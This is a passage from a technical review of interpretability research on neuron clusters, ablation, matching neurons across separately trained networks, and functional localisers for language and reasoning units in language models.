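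### Clusters of copies

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised the modularity score, by more than either of the two penalties on large weights that they tried. They had predicted that it would lower the score by spreading each function over many neurons. Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, but it made the neurons within each cluster more alike.

The proposed explanation is that neurons become near-copies of one another, which gives the network the redundancy to withstand dropout. A network can therefore score high on modularity because its neurons are duplicated, even if its groups of neurons have no clearly distinct functions. Clusters in the robot controller may also reflect duplication, since it was trained with dropout too.

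Duplicate neurons do share a function, though, and grouping them is useful for ablation. Clustering by correlated activations would nearly always put them together, so removing the cluster would reveal a function that removing most random groups would not.

Hod and colleagues considered whether their results came only from such copies. They trained more networks on small photographs without dropout or a penalty on large weights. For damage, F was 1.27 and 0.94 for the two kinds of weight cluster and 1.48 and 1.76 for the two kinds of activation cluster. The effect measure ranged from 0.994 to 1.049. Dropout's copies are therefore not the whole explanation, but at best the typical cluster did only about 10% more damage than a random group. (The paper's figures for coherence on the created images in these networks are identical to its figures for damage, probably because of a copying error,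 so they can't settle the matter.)

### Groups chosen by activity

The difference between upstream and downstream function also helps to explain why neurons that carry information about a class may not be needed to recognise it. Hayne and colleagues measured neuron activations in AlexNet on 2,500 photographs from 50 classes. For each class, they divided the neurons in a layer into four equal groups by selectivity, meaning how much more active a neuron is for that class than for others. They then divided each group into four by overall activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

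They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the target class from each group's activations alone. They also removed each group and counted how many places the target class fell in the network's ranking of answers. The classifier did well with many groups, including neurons that were much more active for other classes than for the target class. Removing those neurons did not stop the network from recognising the target class.

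Only removing the most selective and most active group did much damage. Removing it from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, removing any group from any layer lowered the rank of the correct answer by no more than 60 places. The most selective and most active group was also the most important in three other networks, although other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2.

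Zero ablation itself explains part of this result, because removing neurons with large activations tends to do more damage whatever they have in common. The 16 groups serve as size controls for one another, but Hayne and colleagues do not compare them with random groups of equally active neurons.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) chose neurons by activity in two larger models, the image classifier ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. They scored each neuron by comparing its average activity on one kind of data with its activity on general data, then removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on that kind of data had fallen by a set amount. On average, they had to remove 12.5% of the neurons in ViT's feed-forward layers and 3.4% in Mistral's.

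Removing the neurons for one subject often lowered performance on related subjects too. Removing the neurons for a medical archive, for example, also lowered Mistral's scores on exam questions in anatomy and clinical knowledge. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers worsened Mistral's predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons for those proceedings did. Removing the neurons for computer code raised the score on abstract algebra to 118% of its original level.

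The control was a randomly initialised version of each model. The overlaps between the neurons selected for different subjects formed a similar pattern in these untrained models, although the sizes of the overlaps changed with training. An untrained model has no skills, so some of the pattern must come from the data. Similar images and texts can activate similar neurons even when the weights are random.

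Pochinkov and colleagues also clustered the neurons in each layer by their incoming weights. The neurons selected for a subject were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained models than in the random models, most clearly in the early layers of ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral. This supports shared function only in the upstream sense, because both the clusters and the selection depend on what activates a neuron.

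### Groups chosen by effect

Shilov and colleagues combined the two kinds of information. They scored each neuron on each prompt by

|h × ∂ log p/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top next word. The first factor depends on what drives the neuron, and the second on what the neuron drives. The product is an estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and clustered the resulting graph.

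A group "explained" a prompt if it met three conditions for some set of layers. Removing the group from those layers had to change the prediction substantially, removing nearly everything except the group had to preserve the prediction, and removing nearly everything, including the group, had to change it. In a comparison of methods, the groups explained 9.94% of prompts.

For the baseline, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the same neurons overall and the same group sizes. The shuffled groups explained only 2.91% of prompts. The real groups can't have done better just because they contained influential neurons, since the shuffled groups contained them too. The difference must come from which neurons are grouped together. This is the best evidence here that some groups share a function more than random groups do.

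Groups chosen by activation alone did no better than the shuffled groups, at 2.53% to 2.74%. But the shuffled groups had an advantage, because their neurons had already been chosen for their effect on the output. The result therefore doesn't rule out using activity to find neurons that work together. It would be fairer to compare the activity-based groups with shuffled groups of the same neurons.

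In the main experiment, the best single setting for group size produced groups that explained 5.74% of prompts. Combining six settings raised this to 10.3%, because some useful groups appeared only in coarser or finer partitions. The method found no group that passed the tests for the remaining 90% or so of prompts. Some successful groups also depend heavily on a single member. For example, removing one neuron caused most of the damage in a group that copies names from earlier in a text.

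*ADAG* (2026) clusters the neurons that contribute to a single answer. On a prompt that a language model completed with "Austin" 96.5% of the time, most clusters had little effect when removed individually, as in the image classifiers. However, removing a cluster associated with capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* starts from a task instead of a cluster. Removing a task's most important neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on related tasks and 2.5% on unrelated ones.

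### Groups of neurons or mixtures of neurons?

All these methods assume that a function belongs to some set of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) shows that a network can fail every such test and still keep two functions separate. Suppose one task uses the sum of two neurons' activations and another uses their difference. Removing either neuron disrupts both tasks, but subtracting the neurons' average from each removes only the sum, which disrupts the first task and leaves the second intact.

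Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over a series of time steps, on 11 tasks. They compared two of the tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for two parts of the network such that removing either one harmed only one task, and scored this separation with an index that is 0 when there is none.

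| What they removed | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Mixtures at right angles to each other | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Mixtures at any angle, within limits | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. In the tanh networks, even an algorithm that searched for a better division of the neurons reached only 0.08. Any partition of those neurons, whether by position, wiring or activity, would fail to separate the two functions.

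Mixtures are also much easier to fit to a desired result. In a layer of 200 neurons, a rotation that defines orthogonal mixtures has 19,900 adjustable angles. Saha and colleagues guard against overfitting by testing the mixtures on new data. A baseline comparable to random groups would be to remove random mixtures with the same number of dimensions and to run the same search on an untrained network.

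## How can single neurons be matched between separately trained networks?

Clustering the neurons of one network does not show whether the same clusters exist in another. One way to find out is to look for each neuron's counterpart in the other network, then check whether the counterparts of a cluster's neurons also work as a group.

### Pairing neurons by what activates them

Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, researchers give both networks the same inputs and correlate the activations. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose two runs of a three-neuron network give these correlations:

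| Run 1 | X (run 2) | Y (run 2) | Z (run 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

*Greedy matching* pairs every neuron in run 1 with the most similar neuron in run 2, even if that neuron already has a partner. D and E both pair with X, F pairs with Z, and Y is left over. If we start from run 2 instead, X and Y both pair with D, and E is left over.

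*One-to-one matching* uses every neuron exactly once and maximizes the total correlation. The best of the six possible matchings is D–Y, E–X and F–Z, with a total of 2.2. D gets its second-best match because pairing it with X would leave E with Y and lower the total to 1.8.

Two neurons are *mutual nearest neighbours* if each is the other's best match. Here the pairs are D–X and F–Z, while E and Y have no counterpart. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this rule and calls the pairs "Rosetta Neurons".

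So D's counterpart is X under two of the rules and Y under the third. The choice of rule matters less when a neuron's best match is far better than its second-best.

Trying every one-to-one matching is impossible for a layer of 200 neurons, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. Subtract each correlation from 1 to get a cost. Every one-to-one matching uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column makes all matchings cheaper by the same amount and doesn't change which is cheapest. Subtracting 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the three rows, and then 0.1 from column Y, leaves these costs:

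| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The entries for D–Y, E–X and F–Z are now zero. No entry is negative, so no other matching can have a lower total. Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction.

With any of these rules, picking the best of many candidates will produce some high correlations by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) therefore uses one set of inputs to pick each neuron's partner and another to measure the pair's correlation.

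### Splitting neurons and leaving some out

One-to-one matching needs layers of equal size. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a neuron match several counterparts partially. Each of the m neurons in one layer divides a total weight of 1/m among its matches, and each of the n neurons in the other layer receives a total weight of 1/n. The method chooses the weights that maximize the weighted average correlation between matched neurons.

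Suppose run 2 had only neurons X and Z. Then D, E and F each send 1/3 of the total weight, and X and Z each receive 1/2. The best plan sends all of D to X, all of F to Z, and half of E to each. When the layers are the same size, splitting doesn't help, so soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also notes.

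Soft matching also avoids a misleading result that greedy matching can give. For example, suppose two networks of three neurons each have nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six neurons. Greedy matching gives each small network a perfect score of 1 with the large one, which suggests that the small networks resemble each other. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half of the matching weight of each neuron in a small network has to go to unrelated neurons in the large one.

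But soft matching still matches every neuron, even when no good counterpart exists. It matched half of E to Z, although their correlation is only 0.2. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) introduces a version that matches only part of the total weight, so that some neurons stay unmatched. One simulation compared 100 neurons with two candidate networks. The first contained counterparts of all 100 plus 60 neurons of noise, and the second contained 100 neurons, of which only 80 were counterparts. Full soft matching wrongly scored the second network higher, by 0.415 to 0.339, while partial matching scored the first higher, by 0.715 to 0.645.

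The experimenter has to decide how much mass to transport. Kapoor and colleagues plot the transport cost against the amount transported and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. They acknowledge that this may not work in general.

### How many neurons have a counterpart?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four versions of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They first removed the division into two branches, so that any grouping would have to arise in training. All four networks were nearly 59% accurate. They then correlated the filters of two of the networks on a large set of photographs.

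| Convolutional layer | Filters with a match above 0.5 | Expected number in a random group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 16.6 |
| 2 | 63% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 37% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one filter's activation then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Even so, most filters in the last three layers had no counterpart that met it, though some in the first layer had nearly perfect ones.

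Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching will pair the sixth with something almost unrelated. To look for such cases, they predicted each filter's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's filters, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They could predict a filter, with some loss of accuracy, from an average of 4.7 filters in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the first layer, they also found groups of four filters in each network that together seemed to cover the same range of patterns.

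In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the filters there really differ between runs or the fitting procedure failed.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) was more pessimistic, reporting that almost no single neurons or small sets of neurons matched between networks, even in layers near the input. Layers near the output were similar overall, which the paper attributes to both networks having to produce the same answers.

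Khosla and Williams later tested whether neurons match better than chance, using image classifiers trained from different starting weights. They gradually rotated one network's activations, which replaced its neurons with random mixtures of them. The matching score fell steadily as the mixing increased, in both early and late layers. If the networks had contained the same information but divided it among their neurons in unrelated ways, the score should have stayed about the same. Khosla and Williams suggest that functions like ReLU make single neurons special because these functions act on each neuron separately.

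Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the test on larger networks. The table gives the lowest and highest average correlation of matched neurons across each network's convolutional layers.

| Network | Original neurons | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
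| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

The original neurons match better than the mixtures, by 3% in one layer of ResNet50 and by 202% in one layer of ResNet18. But the mixtures still reach correlations of up to 0.74, so a high correlation on its own is weak evidence that two networks have the same neurons. Neurons within a layer are often correlated, which probably explains why a mixture of them can resemble many neurons in another network.

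Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla also found that nearly all of the eventual agreement appears in the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levels off. They conclude that the agreement comes mainly from the images and the architecture, not from the final solution to the task. Untrained networks agreed much less, so the architecture alone can't explain it.

In their 2026 paper on partial matching, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla generated the image that most strongly excites each neuron in two runs of ResNet-18. The images from the two runs were nearly identical for the best-matched tenth of neurons but looked quite different for the worst-matched tenth. The best-matched neurons also matched less well after random mixing, so the matches are not just a result of searching through many candidates.

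### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Language models give lower figures. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They built the comparison with random mixtures into their measure. For each neuron i, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another run m, and subtracted the highest correlation with any random mixture of that run's neurons in a layer. They averaged the difference over the other four runs:

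ϱᵢ = (1/4) Σₘ [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j)]

Here ρ is the correlation with neuron j of run m, and ρ̄ is the correlation with mixture j. The result is the neuron's *excess correlation*, and Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this value is above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT2-small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold to each pair of runs separately. The invented neuron below shows the difference.

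| | Run b | Run c | Run d | Run e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Best random mixture | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Excess correlation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Gurnee and colleagues would not call this neuron universal, because its average is below 0.5, but Nandan and colleagues would count it as universal relative to runs b and c. Such cases are probably uncommon, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best correlation usually varies little from run to run.

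The choice of threshold matters more. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4, but only 2.41% had one above 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers. This compares the same neurons at different times in one run, so it shows that the "universal" label is stable but adds little evidence that functions recur between runs.

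Many universal neurons have simple functions, such as responding to one particular word, to a comma just before the current word, or to medical text. Near-duplicates are common. For example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 universal neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The number of universal neurons therefore overstates the number of universal functions, and when both runs contain several near-duplicates, how they are paired is partly arbitrary.

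### Do universal neurons matter more?

Nandan and colleagues found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions a lot, while setting all the non-universal neurons to zero changed them very little. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

GPT2-small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, of which about 2,100 were universal and 34,800 were not. Normally the larger group would do more damage, but here it did far less. Taken literally, the result means the model hardly needs 94% of its feed-forward neurons. That would be remarkable, and a simpler explanation might be that the experiment differed from its description. The first thing to check would be a control group of equal size, which the paper does not describe.

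The control group also needs the same number of neurons in each layer as the universal group, because removing universal neurons from the first layer did much more damage than removing them from any other layer. The control neurons should have weights of similar size, since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights.

### Matching by weights

We can also pair neurons by their weights, for example to merge two networks by averaging them. Take the network of neurons A, B and C from the first section, and a copy in which A and C are swapped. Both output 2 for the input (1, 0). If we average their weights position by position, positions 1 and 3 each hold a blend of A and C, with incoming weights of 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. For the same input, B and both blends have an activation of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0. If we first swap A and C back in the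 copy, averaging leaves the network unchanged.

Ainsworth and colleagues propose three algorithms for reordering one network's neurons to match another's, one of which compares weights. A neuron's weights are listed in the order of the neurons in the neighbouring layers, so this algorithm can't match each layer independently. It matches neurons one-to-one in one layer at a time and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. Ainsworth and colleagues used their methods to merge separately trained ResNets that classify small photographs, and found no rise in error anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. They also give a counterexample in which reordering isn't enough to prevent a rise in error.

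A successful merge shows that the reordering as a whole is good, but not that each pair of neurons has the same function, because a network with many redundant neurons may tolerate quite a few mismatched pairs. A failed merge doesn't show that the functions differ either. If one network uses one neuron where the other uses three, no reordering will line them up.

Comparing more than two runs is harder. If neuron D in run 1 matches X in run 2, and X matches some neuron in run 3, D should match that neuron too, but matching each pair of runs separately doesn't guarantee this. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for many networks repeatedly aligns one network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network, since the others may not yet be aligned with each other. The paper proposes merging the networks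 in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so that eight networks need three rounds.

### Giving neurons a fixed place

Researchers can also design networks so that neurons with the same number correspond from the start. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with one neuron per pixel in each of ten hidden layers. They added a fixed rule, modelled on the Game of Life, that adjusts each neuron's output according to the average activity around the same position in the layer's input. The rule ties each neuron to a place in the image.

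| | Ordinary networks | Networks with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of same-numbered neurons, first layer | about 0 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of same-numbered neurons, last layer | about 0 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy after averaging the weights of five runs | 10.1% | 88.8% |

An accuracy of 10.1% is what guessing would achieve. The individual networks with the rule reached 96.1%, so even they lost something from averaging.

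The ordinary networks were still very similar overall, scoring between 0.89 and 0.97 on CKA, which compares how two layers arrange the inputs and ignores the order of the neurons. Cohen and Gilmore infer that each run spreads the same information over its neurons in its own way. But a reshuffle, in which every neuron has an exact counterpart under another number, would also produce a correlation near 0 between same-numbered neurons. Telling these two explanations apart would require matching the neurons first.

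Some of the agreement under the rule comes from the design, not training. In the deeper layers, the correlation between networks with the main rule rose from 0.11 before training to 0.83 after, so most of their agreement is learned. With another rule, the correlation was already 0.91 before training. A third rule, closely related to the main one, gave the highest accuracy of the ten tested, but its trained networks did not agree at all.

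Groups of adjacent neurons are much more meaningful in these networks. In the networks with the main rule, about 70% of strongly correlated pairs were within two pixels of each other, compared with 2% in ordinary networks. In the deeper layers, separate runs also agreed mainly in broad patterns. The correlation between runs was 0.49 for patterns that repeat every 3.7 pixels, but only 0.05 for those that repeat every 1.6 pixels. Patches of neighbouring neurons therefore match better between runs than the fine differences between neurons do.

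### From pairs to groups

To repeat a group's removal in another run, an experimenter can remove each member's counterpart. This won't work well for most arbitrary groups, because too few members have counterparts. If 5.71% of neurons are universal, a random group of 20 contains about one universal neuron.

Even if every neuron in a group has a counterpart in another network, the counterparts might have a different effect on the output, because correlated activations only show that neurons respond similarly to the same inputs. The counterparts' effect has to be tested separately by ablating them.

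Conversely, two groups can do the same job even though none of their neurons match. Suppose we test two steering networks on images of four left turns of different sharpness and four right turns. The first network has one neuron with an activation of 1 for every left turn and 0 for every right turn. The second has four neurons, each with an activation of 1 for a different left turn and 0 for everything else. All five neurons have the same outgoing weight. Each of the four has a correlation of 0.38 with the single neuron, so none would match at a threshold of 0.5. But removing all four changes the output by exactly as much as removing the single neuron, on every image.

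The same functions can therefore recur in every run even if few neurons match one-to-one, because each run can divide those functions among its neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that promote a particular set of words become increasingly common from about halfway through the layers, until neurons that suppress such a set predominate near the end. This pattern was very consistent between runs, although only about 1.3% of neurons were universal.

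A low share is equally compatible with functions that don't recur at all. Similarity between whole layers doesn't settle whether functions recur either. Li and colleagues found that neurons' average activations differ widely within a network but have almost the same distribution in every network. Such similarity can make even arbitrary groups of neurons match between runs.

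## Do regions defined by what they do recur from one network to another?

If separately trained networks divide a function among their neurons differently, researchers can look for the function in each network separately instead of matching neurons between networks. They apply the same test to every network, use the results to select neurons, and compare what those neurons do. Neuroscientists find regions in individual brains this way and call the test a functional localiser.

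Of the two steering networks described earlier, one has a single neuron for all left turns and the other has a separate neuron for each of four left turns. One possible test scores each neuron by its average activation on the four left turns minus its average on four right turns. The single neuron scores 1, the four neurons score 0.25 each, and neurons unrelated to turning score about 0. The test finds the left-turn neurons in both networks, although one-to-one matching would have failed.

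But the experimenter still has to choose how many neurons to take. Taking only the top neuron from each network leaves out three quarters of the second region's function, while taking the top four adds three irrelevant neurons to the first region. The test would also find a top four in an untrained network, so selection alone isn't evidence of a region. The selected neurons also have to behave as expected on new inputs, and removing them has to do more damage than removing random ones.

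### Language units in ten models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed their localiser from brain research. They gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, the same material that neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They recorded the units at the output of each block of layers. A model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units has 131,072 of these. For each unit, they calculated

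t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of its activation on sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are the same for made-up words. A unit that averages 2 on sentences and 1.5 on made-up words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, has a t of 5.5. A unit that averages 12 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10, has a t of only 2.2. The ranking therefore favours units that distinguish sentences consistently over units that merely have large activations. The researchers called the top 1% the model's language units.

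On new material, these units responded more strongly to natural language than to equations, computer code or random characters. Randomly chosen units had a different pattern of responses.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed language units from ten models and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of other units, chosen at random three times. The table averages their scores over the ten models and three sets of language tests. The intact models averaged 73.3%.

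| Share of units removed | Score without language units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.25% | 55.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.8% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

In one of these sets of tests, the model has to pick which of two sentences is grammatical. With 1% of units removed, the accuracy of six of the ten models fell to within about six percentage points of 50%, which is what guessing would give.

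In all ten models, therefore, language performance depends heavily on a small set of units. The size of the gap is less certain, because the random units came from the whole model while the language units tend to cluster in particular layers. If those layers are more sensitive to damage, some of the gap comes from the layers rather than the units. Random units from the same layers would be a fairer baseline.

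The function is also more concentrated in some models than in others. Removing 0.125% of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by less than two. The same percentage of units can cover most of the function in one model and very little in another, as in the steering example.

The damage from removing the units also doesn't show that they are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words.

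### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for social inference. For reasoning, they compared hard sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, to easy sums, with numbers between 1 and 20. For social inference, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten stories about an outdated photograph or map. They report specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and specialised social units in four.

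They expected that removing reasoning units would do more damage on harder maths questions, and they name Phi-3.5-Mini as one of the models where it did. But that model lost 14 percentage points on the easiest questions and only 5 on the hardest. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and the model originally scored only 7 points above that on the hardest questions. It lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing there, compared with half on the easiest. The result therefore supports the prediction if the loss is measured as a share of that advantage, but not if it is measured in percentage points.

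Some of the models could hardly have shown a loss. Falcon-7B, for example, scored 24.8% on the maths questions before the researchers removed anything, so it had no measurable skill to damage.

The localisers may also have picked the wrong units. A unit that responds to any three-digit number would pass the test for reasoning, because the hard sums contain three-digit numbers and the easy ones don't. With only ten stories of each kind, many of the top 1% of units for social inference could have ranked that high by chance. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning regions fail to recur. AlKhamissi and colleagues also caution that they used one benchmark for each ability and no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

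### Attribution patching

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda, takes a similar approach with larger models and many more tests. It covers 46 tasks in four domains: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama).

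The researchers picked neurons for each task by attribution patching, which works as follows.

1. Write pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
2. Run the model on both problems and record every feed-forward neuron's activation just before the answer.
3. Calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each activation would change the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one.
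4. Give each neuron the score

   (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z,

   where z is its activation and L is the preference.
5. Add up the scores over all the pairs in the task, and keep the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons.

If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the original problem and 2 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4, its score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This estimates how far the preference would fall if the neuron had its activation from the alternative problem instead. Like Shilov and colleagues' score, this one reflects both what activates a neuron and what the neuron affects, whereas the localiser for language units used only what activates it.

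Making the replacements one at a time would be far too slow, because Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million feed-forward neurons and each would need its own run for every problem. The gradient gives estimates for all the neurons at once.

The estimates are exact only if the preference changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the preference is max(a, b), where a is 1 and b is 0.9 on the original problem and both are 0 on the alternative. Attribution patching scores a at 1 and b at 0. But replacing only a with 0 lowers the preference by just 0.1, because the maximum is then b, which is still 0.9.

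The method also ignores any neuron whose activation is the same for both problems. A neuron that the model needs for every sum would score zero if it was equally active for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The method therefore selects only neurons that matter for the difference between the two problems, and can miss others that the task requires.

### Overlap between tasks

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of selected neurons the two tasks share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task used 1,000 neurons, these averages would correspond to about 229 and 58 shared neurons.

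Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a million would share only about one neuron. So the sets of neurons important for tasks from different domains overlap much more than random sets do, partly because the important neurons are concentrated in the same layers.

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model did a second task, replaced their activations with the values from the second task's alternative problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. The average drops in accuracy given earlier, 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains, come from this test.

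| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on own domain | Drop on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall averages mostly describe formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average drop would be 19.1% instead of 25.9%. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words. For social reasoning, the drops on its own tasks and on other tasks did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

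The size of the drops also depends on the replacement values, which push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal reasoning neurons' values lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9%, but setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2%. Setting them to zero still affected other domains less, lowering accuracy there by 0.7%.

The regions have no clear border. When the researchers kept the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains, but when they kept the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times. Larger sets inevitably dilute the difference somewhat, but it also seems that the most specialised neurons are few and that the rest have progressively more general uses.

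### Two different language regions

Removing Han and colleagues' language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning tasks, whereas removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units left models unable to do anything. These results are compatible because the two tests select different kinds of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences to made-up words, which finds units that the model needs to read at all, while the neurons Han and colleagues found by comparing "the key" with "the keys" handle one point of grammar.

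The ablations differ too. On an arithmetic task, Han and colleagues replaced the language neurons' activations with those from a nearly identical sum, which should not disrupt how the model reads the problem. So even if both "language regions" recur in every model, the two may consist of different neurons or do different jobs.

### Do the models agree?

Two statistics in the study are easy to confuse. One compares the neurons' grouping of tasks with the domains of neuroscience, and the other compares the models with each other.

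For the comparison with neuroscience, Han and colleagues averaged the overlaps across the six models, had an algorithm sort the 46 tasks into four clusters, and calculated the adjusted Rand index. It takes every pair of tasks and checks whether two groupings agree on putting the pair together, then corrects for chance. If N is the number of pairs, A and B are the numbers that each grouping puts together, and C is the number that both put together, the index is

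(C − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

Suppose six tasks belong to the domains {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, but the clusters are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then N is 15, A is 6, B is 7 and C is 4. The index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and random groupings score about 0. The neurons' clusters scored 0.78 against the four domains.

Clustering the tasks by the wording of their prompts gave values between 0.04 and 0.39, depending on the similarity measure, so shared vocabulary does not fully explain the 0.78. But the 0.78 comes from averaged data, so it cannot be used to judge how closely one model resembles another.

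For that, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Here are invented overlaps for two models.

| Pair of tasks | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and code | 14% | 11% |
| Arithmetic and physics | 5% | 2% |
| Arithmetic and grammar | 1% | 3% |

In both models, overlap is largest between arithmetic and code, but the other two rows are in opposite order. Two of the three comparisons between rows match and one doesn't, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. For the real models, tau averaged 0.70, which means about 85% of comparisons matched. For the damage done by ablation, it averaged 0.59, which means about 80% matched.

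So the pattern of overlap between tasks is what recurs. Comparing these patterns didn't require matching neurons between models, because reordering a model's neurons leaves every overlap unchanged. Two models could have a tau of 1 even if no neuron in one responded like any neuron in the other.

### Does the pattern come from the prompts?

All six models worked on the same problems, which might have produced similar patterns whatever the models had learned. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, where it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem.

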